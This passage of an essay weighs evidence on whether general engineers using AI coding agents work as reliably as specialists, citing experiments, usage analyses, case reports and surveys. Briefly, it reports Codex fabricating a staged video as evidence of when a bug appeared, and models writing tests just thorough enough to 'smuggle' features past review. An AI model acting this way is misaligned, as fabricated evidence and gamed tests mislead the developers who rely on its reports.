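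The fastest participant, who didn't have ChatGPT, finished in 29 minutes, while the three successful ChatGPT users took 48, 75 and 137. This participant started by trying out the registration page, then followed the code from there to see what happened at each step. One person's result can't show that this approach is better than using an assistant, but it suggests that a good understanding of the program can help more than a 2024 chat model. Current agents can follow code through a project by themselves, so they would need much less help from the user than ChatGPT did here.

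### Code that someone else has to extend

*Echoes of AI* tested whether code written with AI is harder for the next developer to change. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In late 2024, some of them added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then received one of the finished versions at random and had to develop it further without AI.

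The developers who inherited AI-assisted code worked about as fast as the others and produced code of similar quality. Borg and colleagues measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has features known to make it hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. Borg works for the company that makes CodeHealth, but the time measurements, which don't depend on the score, also showed no clear difference.

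This result is reassuring about maintainability, which is one part of quality. It's weaker evidence about reliability, because Borg and colleagues gave the second group only valid solutions. If developers using AI had produced more code that didn't work, the comparison wouldn't show it. Developers in the first stage also worked in the way they preferred, so those with and without AI may have differed in more than their tools. AI use in that stage was associated with a median time saving of about 31%.

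The assistants of 2024 mostly completed lines or answered questions, so their users still decided how the code fitted together. The evidence on agents is less encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms began using agents, developers produced more code, but reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

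This isn't a randomized trial, so reviewers might ask for more revisions because the changes are bigger or because they trust agents less. Even if the drafts are worse, the firms' finished software may be just as reliable provided the reviewers catch the extra faults, in which case they would deserve some of the credit for the merged changes.

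## Records of real use: 400,000 Claude Code sessions

In most of the experiments, people did a task that researchers had chosen, sometimes because it contained a trap. Usage records show how well people do with an agent in their own work, but nobody assigns the tasks at random, and people rarely check the results.

In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Everyone in the analysis used Claude Code, so it can only help compare general engineers with specialists who have the same AI. It excludes runs in which a person or script gives Claude one instruction and lets it work alone.

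### How Claude rated the sessions

Claude Sonnet 4.6, not a researcher, read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-level scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. In the web shop with the invoices, someone who wrote "fix the invoice page" would probably get a low rating, while someone who asked for a check that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer, and a test with two customers, would get a higher one.

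Claude also inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary. It was instructed not to treat coding itself as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer.

Finally, Claude judged whether the person had achieved what they set out to do. Anthropic calls a session a "verified success" if Claude judged it successful and the transcript also contains hard evidence, such as a passing test suite or a commit (a saved change to the project) that matches the work. Between 26% and 30% of sessions meet this standard. The rest didn't necessarily fail, since someone who asks how a program works may get a correct answer without producing a test or commit.

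### Occupation and expertise

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%. At least partial success was almost equally common, at 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of the software group on verified success, and managers came out slightly ahead of it. (Managers may simply be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted, which can count as evidence.)

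Expertise at the task made a bigger difference. Anthropic estimated its effect by comparing sessions that matched on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and whether the user had a software occupation. The estimated value is what the job might cost on a freelance marketplace, a rough proxy for difficulty. "Trouble" means clear evidence that something went wrong, such as a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

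| | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| After trouble: verified success | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| After trouble: at least partial success | 60% | 80% to 81% |
| After trouble: failed with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% |

A programmer's general skills therefore seem to matter less than they used to, while knowing the task still matters a lot. This counts against the bold claim about general engineers, whose main advantage over an accountant or a lawyer is that they can code. If an accountant can now get a working script from Claude, the engineer's advantage on accounting software shrinks. However, the occupation figures seem to be plain averages, so they may compare a lawyer's small script with an engineer's much larger job. The figures also don't distinguish web developers from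 CUDA specialists.

### Where a general engineer falls on the scale

The small gap between intermediates and experts is the most encouraging result here for general engineers. An engineer who usually builds web pages and now has to change a database knows to ask what happens if the change fails halfway, and can have Claude test that. If this is enough for an intermediate rating, the engineer can expect verified success in about 28% of sessions, against 33% for the database specialist. Their rates of at least partial success differ by only about one percentage point. An employer might accept the slightly lower success rates in exchange for someone who can work on many parts of a product.

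The same engineer may be a novice at GPU kernels. Someone who doesn't know that threads have to wait for one another can't ask Claude to check that they do. Novices reached verified success less than half as often as experts, and the gap was widest when sessions ran into trouble. Most of the benefit of expertise therefore comes from knowing a field reasonably well, and a general engineer doesn't yet have that knowledge in a truly unfamiliar field.

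The novice figures may still understate how often software engineers succeed in areas new to them. A software engineer who is new to kernels can read an error message and undo a bad change, which many other novices can't. The adjustment for occupation removes average differences between software workers and others, but Anthropic gives no separate success rates for software engineers whom Claude rated as novices.

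Even on the favourable reading, experts do slightly better. That reading supports the view that a competent general engineer is nearly as reliable as a specialist using the same agent, but not that the engineer is more reliable.

### Whether expertise is counted twice

Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so some behaviour can raise both ratings. For example, asking for tests is a sign of expertise, and passing tests are hard evidence of success. If experts and novices both got 80% of their tasks right, but experts left hard evidence in 40% of those successful sessions and novices in 20%, verified success would be 32% for experts and 16% for novices. That is almost exactly the gap in the data, even though both groups' work would be correct equally often.

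That can't be the whole explanation, because novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence. But the direction of causation is uncertain there too. A user whose problem Claude solves at once has no chance to look confused, while one who sees it fail repeatedly may start giving vague instructions and so look like a novice in the transcript.

The figures for troubled sessions may also overstate how often experts recover, because correcting Claude raises a user's expertise rating and pushing back on its output counts as a sign of trouble. Some of the experts' "recoveries" may be sessions in which a demanding user asked for a few changes and got them. Novices who missed a mistake would have had no trouble to recover from, and Claude could have counted their faulty work as a success.

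Differences in difficulty probably make the comparison understate what experts can do. The average estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top, so experts were getting stuck on harder problems. Anthropic suggests that this may explain part of the gap in recovery rates. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so that explanation works only if novices who get stuck on routine work are unusually weak users. The small difference between intermediates and experts may also understate what experts can do, since two jobs with the same estimated price can differ a lot in difficulty.

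Anthropic was also studying its own product, and a Claude model was judging Claude's work. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to distrust the overall success rates. But a generous judge would raise everyone's success rate and wouldn't necessarily create a gap between novices and experts.

### Checking the rater against people

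Anthropic validated the ratings mostly with other automatic measures. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as writing or changing code had code changes in the separate usage logs. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on "the majority of sessions", though two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic argues that the sessions may be too long and complex for people's labels to be a reliable standard.

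Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) did collect such labels in *SWE-chat*. Their dataset has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, whose developers had installed a tool that records their work with agents. Two of the researchers labelled samples of 100 sessions by hand, and the team tested how well models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reproduced those labels.

When Sonnet 4.6 rated sessions' success from 0 to 100, its agreement with the two people's combined ratings was 0.60, where 1 is perfect. No other model tested scored as high. The two people's agreement with each other was only 0.50. This suggests that the model judges a session's success about as well as a person does, but also that people often disagree about it.

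Sonnet 4.6 did much worse at sorting users into categories such as "expert nitpickers", who know the field and make precise corrections, "vague requesters" and "mind changers". It matched the human label in only 46% of sessions, the lowest score among 11 models. The best model reached 69%, and the two people agreed with each other 79% of the time. The categories and instructions differed from those for Anthropic's five levels, so 46% isn't the accuracy of the expertise ratings. But both tasks require the model to recognise expertise from what someone types.

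If Claude often confuses intermediate users with experts, the real difference between them may be larger than the small one measured. Suppose true experts succeed 40% of the time and true intermediates 25%, and there are equally many of each. If Claude mislabels a third of each group as the other, the sessions it labels "expert" will succeed 35% of the time and those it labels "intermediate" 30%. The real gap of 15 points would then appear to be five, the same as the gap Anthropic found. Such mistakes would make competent general engineers look closer to specialists than they are.

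Comparing the same engineer in familiar and unfamiliar areas would be a stronger test, because it would remove differences in general ability. Anthropic's sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so its comparisons are mostly between different people.

### What users corrected in public sessions

In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their turns, while the agent stopped to ask a question on only about 3%. Users therefore mostly had to notice problems themselves, which is the skill labeled *d* in the reliability formula. The study doesn't report success by type of user, so its data neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's expertise gap.

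Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the users' commits. Users deleted most of the rest, and agents replaced some of it. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call "vibe coding", 65% of the agent's code was kept. They note that the agent's code may have been better in those sessions, or the users may have checked it less carefully.

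A security scan gives some reason to suspect weaker checking. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, before and after each commit:

| Who wrote the committed code | New security findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.12 |
| The person and the agent | 0.15 |
| The agent, almost entirely | 0.47 |

These findings are unconfirmed warnings. A third of them come from a single rule, which flags build settings that refer to outside code by a label whose owner can later point it at different code. People also chose how much to use agents, so projects with heavy use may differ in other ways. Even so, a session that commits code with one of these flaws could pass its tests and count as a verified success under Anthropic's measure.

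Overall success looks similar in the two datasets. Baumann and colleagues, using the same Claude model as the judge, gave 87.5% of sessions a score of at least 50 out of 100. Their data miss many sessions in which the developer gave up and committed nothing, so the true rate is probably lower. If such sessions made up a fifth of the total and scored zero, the average score would fall from 73 to 59. Anthropic's records include sessions without a commit, so they can show novices giving up.

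### Experienced users of Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the code editor Cursor and measured users' experience independently of the conversation. Users accepted about 6% more of the agent's work for every additional 6.6 years of work experience (one standard deviation), according to the newsletter RDEL's summary of the study, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*

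A higher acceptance rate could mean better drafts or less careful checking. Sarkar's planning data suggest better drafts. The same increase in experience made users 1.6 percentage points more likely to plan with the agent before asking for code, and people who planned first accepted more of its work. LeadDev, a news site for software engineers, reports that nearly two-thirds of users' first messages simply asked the agent to implement something. Experienced users may be raising *p* in the formula by asking for the right thing.

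This points in the same direction as Anthropic's result, and both suggest that extra skill brings only a modest gain among already competent people. But Sarkar measured years at work, so a web developer with 20 years' experience counts as highly experienced even when writing their first GPU kernel. The result may therefore favour experienced engineers in general, whether or not they specialise in the task.

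### After the session ends

Cursor's *The productivity impact of coding agents* reports that, in Sarkar's study, companies merged 39% more changes once the agent became the default. RDEL adds that there was no significant change in reverts, which undo merged changes. That is mildly reassuring, since a surge of badly broken code should have led to more reverts. But companies rarely revert code just because it is hard to maintain, and a hidden security flaw may stay in place for years.

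*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't, and found a less favourable result. Adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded. Warnings from automatic code checkers and code complexity both rose and stayed higher. The two findings are compatible, because code can get harder to work with even if it never breaks badly enough for anyone to undo it.

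A commit also falls well short of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimates, from data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. Both figures measure volume, not correctness, but they are a reason not to treat a commit as proof that the work was useful.

None of these studies break down the later outcomes by the user's expertise at the task, so they could miss it if specialists' code lasted much better than general engineers' code. SWE-chat could help test this because it links sessions to commits in public projects. Researchers could have specialists rate each user's expertise from the user's instructions alone, without seeing how the session ended, and then check a year later which commits had needed repair.

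## What engineers and companies report

Most of the experiments lasted a few hours, while many software projects take weeks or months. First-hand reports cover whole projects and often explain why something went well or badly. They can't show how often either outcome occurs, because people mostly write about surprising successes and disasters.

Chance makes single reports even less informative. Software engineer Dan Luu had coding agents repeat a few tasks many times for *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. When the task was to speed up a piece of code, runs of a single OpenAI model had a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. The best and worst averages among all the OpenAI models and settings in that test were only 6.9 points apart. Two engineers can therefore give the same model the same task and honestly report very different results.

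### One engineer in place of a team

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, planned for four engineers and then gave to one. The project was a system for people without an account to sign documents digitally, and it had to work with the bank's older software. In August and September 2025, the engineer delivered five features in nine weeks, half the planned time. One AI agent helped work out the requirements, and another turned them into detailed specifications. The engineer then supervised GitHub Copilot as it wrote the business rules, and let Devin write the routine parts by itself.

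The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes. All 113 integration tests passed, but the bank doesn't release a feature until all its tests pass, so the pass rate had to be 100%. Agents also wrote the tests from the same specifications as the code. The engineer reviewed and added to the tests, but they could still easily have missed anything a specification left out. The defect count is more informative. People checked each feature before release and found one defect in total, and the paper reports none after release.

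The time saving depends on the baseline. The four-engineer team had usually delivered four or five features in 12 weeks, so five would have taken it 12 to 15 weeks, not the planned 18. One person finished in nine weeks, which is still impressive. The paper also reports that effort fell from 8.93 to 2.2 hours per "complexity point", but this is probably a mistake. At that rate, the project's 890 points would have taken 1,958 hours, and there are only 1,512 hours in nine weeks. Another table gives 2.2 points per hour, which is plausible for one person.

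This engineer had worked at the bank for four years and knew its systems well, so the project doesn't show what a newcomer could do. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the engineer's expertise rather than replacing it. One of them was the engineer, so the study had no independent observer. Most of the rework came from undocumented behaviour in older systems. When a specification left it out, the agents wrote code that conflicted with it.

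The engineer knew less about accessibility (making software usable for people with disabilities) and relied more on agents for it. The project's one reported defect was an accessibility bug. A single bug could have turned up in any area, but the bank did require an accessibility specialist to approve every feature.

*From Horizontal Layering to Vertical Integration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger savings at two companies. It compares layered teams, with separate specialists for the front end, back end and testing, to engineers who use AI to build a whole feature, from the user interface to the database.

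| Project | Engineers with AI | Estimate for a layered team |
|---|---|---|
| Business management system | 4 people, 12 person-months | about 15 people, 100 person-months |
| Customer management system | 1 person, 1.5 person-months | 6 people, 50 person-months |

No layered team built either system for comparison, so the savings depend on how accurate the estimates are. Five of the seven authors work full-time for the company that built the second system and advised on the first, and a sixth works there part-time.

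The proposed explanation is sensible, though. Five departments have ten pairs that may need to coordinate, while one engineer working alone has none. Each handover can also lose information, as when a developer misreads a product manager's document. Fewer handovers could therefore make software more reliable as well as cheaper, but they also give a second person fewer chances to notice a mistake. Zhang and colleagues give no defect counts, so they can't show which effect is larger. They report only that a person had to approve every line of AI-written code.

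They advise companies to build teams around specialists who use AI to do much more within their own field, and found this more common at the first company than engineers taking on every role. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats tiny teams that cover everything as an untested hypothesis, and predicts that specialists' roles will change before they disappear. These two projects are weak evidence for Fowler's forecast that companies will need fewer narrow specialists, though it may still come true.

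### Old ciphers and new codebreakers

In autumn 2026, people with little training in codebreaking began solving historical ciphers that specialists had listed as unsolved for years. Carter Church, an AI engineer at the security company SentinelOne, decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image and had a solution six hours later. Church told AFP that the work required learning "very little" about codebreaking or the period (The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026).

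The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in 24 lines of cipher. Several signs can stand for the same common letter of the alphabet, which hides how often it occurs. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model transcribed about 1,300 marks from a blurry scan and sorted them into 155 different signs. The model then linked the letter to a partial key that a historian had catalogued, and ran a program to work out the rest.

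Church argues that a wrong key has practically no chance of producing text that makes sense and fits the history. Each sign appears about eight times on average, so a wrong guess will usually produce nonsense somewhere else in the letter. Five signs appear only once, and their meanings are still uncertain. Church also had Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who maintains an online list of unsolved ciphers, verify the solution.

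Tomokiyo said in October that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on that list since mid-September. These solutions are stronger evidence than a single success would be, and less selective than most first-hand reports, because the list wasn't compiled from cases where AI happened to work. They don't give a success rate per attempt, though, because a cipher counts as solved even if 50 people failed before one succeeded. Specialists also may not have tried very hard to solve these ciphers. Church pointed out that historians have more important problems, so many ciphers go unattended.

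Most of these solutions are evidence about the first comparison, between newcomers with AI and specialists without it. Church used a single prompt, which suggests that they are even stronger evidence of what the model can do alone.

In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) attributes such results to AI being good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing. Readers disputed the solution he described, which was to a two-line cipher in a book from 1653. One linked to a refutation, and another repeated an unsourced Wikipedia claim that the original edition doesn't contain the cipher. If that claim is right, someone who knows old books could have avoided the problem by first asking which edition the cipher came from. The solution to a short cipher is also harder to check, because a wrong key is more likely to produce readable text.

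### Knowing what to ask for

Church could describe the whole job in one sentence, because a letter is decoded when someone can read it. But most software has unwritten requirements, and someone new to the area may not know they exist.

In *Expertise in the age of AI*, the developer Oren Eini (Ayende) describes a team lead who had spent a few days with Claude Code on the back end of a feature that would normally take a senior developer about a month. When Eini asked about the front end, the lead replied, "I'm going to let Matt's Claude handle that." Matt leads the front-end team, and everyone had access to the same Claude.

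Eini had already asked Claude to build an interface for a feature, and got a working one in less time than it would have taken to describe the job to a colleague. It was good enough for a small demonstration, but the company won't use it because it is much less polished than a front-end developer's work. To improve it, Eini would have to learn the company's conventions, its library of ready-made components and what its designers expect.

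Eini adds that he wouldn't know to ask about some front-end problems, even if Claude could solve them. For example, a back-end engineer who always uses a mouse may never ask whether people can reach every button with the keyboard, so the interface may work for the engineer but be unusable for customers who can't use a mouse.

This is close to the second comparison, between a general engineer and a specialist who both have the same AI. But it is only an expectation, because Matt hadn't built the interface yet. Eini was comparing Claude's version with what front-end developers usually produce, and described a lack of polish, not errors.

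The same problem affects how engineers judge AI-written tests. Luu asked people why they thought models were great at testing and found that they had done almost no testing before. People who cared about testing rated the same kind of tests between worthless and slightly useful. The compiler engineer Em Chu told Luu that models aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". The tests rarely cover the unusual combinations of inputs that a good tester would try.

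First-hand reports from engineers working outside their specialty may be too positive. Someone who doesn't know what good tests look like may praise AI-written tests that a specialist would criticize.

### Testing code without understanding it

Yet Luu also finds real bugs in code he doesn't understand. One project used CRDTs, which let several people edit their own copies of data and merge them later, and Luu says he knows nothing about them. He mostly uses fuzzing. A fuzzer written by a model often finds serious bugs within minutes, but it misses basic cases unless someone tells the model how to vary the inputs. Luu then has several agents check each reported bug independently, which removes many false alarms.

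Luu spent about ten years at Centaur, a processor company with as many test engineers as designers. It kept about 1,000 machines running tests and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. So when Luu works on unfamiliar code, he is a generalist in the code's subject but a specialist in testing. His results suggest that skill at verification carries over to new fields better than knowledge of a particular field does. They don't show that an engineer without this background would find the same bugs.

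That background also makes Luu suspicious of convincing evidence. He once asked OpenAI's Codex which change had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it produced a video in which the feature worked before a certain change and failed after it. Luu tried the program by hand and found that the video came from an artificial setup built to show the bug. In his experience, about half of agents' explanations of when a bug first appeared are wrong if they only have to give an explanation. Making them run the code to check removes most of the wrong ones.

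Luu's most impressive result is a program that plays the board game Azul. He knew nothing about game-playing AI, and every approach the model suggested was bad. Even so, he reports that the program was better than any human player after about five hours of his own time, and well ahead of every other Azul program after about 20. The Azul world champion, who had not tested it thoroughly, said it "def seems stronger than me".

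Many other people had built Azul programs with coding agents, often spending more time than Luu did, but most of the programs were fairly weak. Luu thinks these people measured the wrong things and fixed symptoms instead of causes. For example, a program can get much better at beating its own earlier versions without getting any better against people. At one point, Luu's program nearly always started in the second column of the board. He swapped the columns around in some of the training games so that the program would learn when the others were worth filling. Just making the second column less attractive would have fixed only the symptom.

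The game has a clear winner, so Luu could tell whether his changes helped, but he still had to choose the right opponents. He expects that someone with machine-learning experience would have found all this trivial. He also thinks that AI increases experts' productivity more than other people's, though he didn't measure this.

### What developers say in surveys

Surveys also reach people whose projects were too ordinary to write about. None of the large surveys directly measures how often developers' work outside their own area is correct, but some ask developers where they rely on AI.

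SlashData, a research company, surveyed more than 11,500 people in 95 countries in early 2026, according to its *2 AI software developer insights you need to know in Q2 2026*. Among developers who use AI coding tools, 46% have AI do more than half of their code generation or bug fixing. The share is lowest for editing existing code, at 40%. SlashData's *AI in the Developer Workflow* explains that the tools lack context, tend to do too much and behave unpredictably. General engineers who take over someone else's code also lack context.

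Developers also seem to use AI less when mistakes would cost more. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). ADMIN Magazine's *Sonar Survey Shows How Developers Rank AI’s Effectiveness* gives these figures:

| Where developers use AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Prototypes | 88% |
| Internal software that isn't critical | 83% |
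| Applications for customers | 73% |
| Critical services | 58% |

Some of the drop may only be because fewer developers work on critical services. Still, 58% is high for software where failures are expensive.

The closest evidence on unfamiliar work is a February 2026 survey that Stack Overflow ran in partnership with OpenAI. *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that more developers than ever use AI to learn at work, but they check its answers against other online sources and still find it hard to trust. In Stack Overflow's larger 2025 survey, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI-written code, down from 43% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

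If Luu is right about testing, developers' trust in AI depends on how much they know as well as on how good the code is. Low trust would then be an unreliable sign of bad code, and an unreliable protection against it. A developer might distrust AI in a familiar field, where its mistakes are easy to see, and accept similar work in an unfamiliar one. A survey could test this by asking the same people about both kinds of work.
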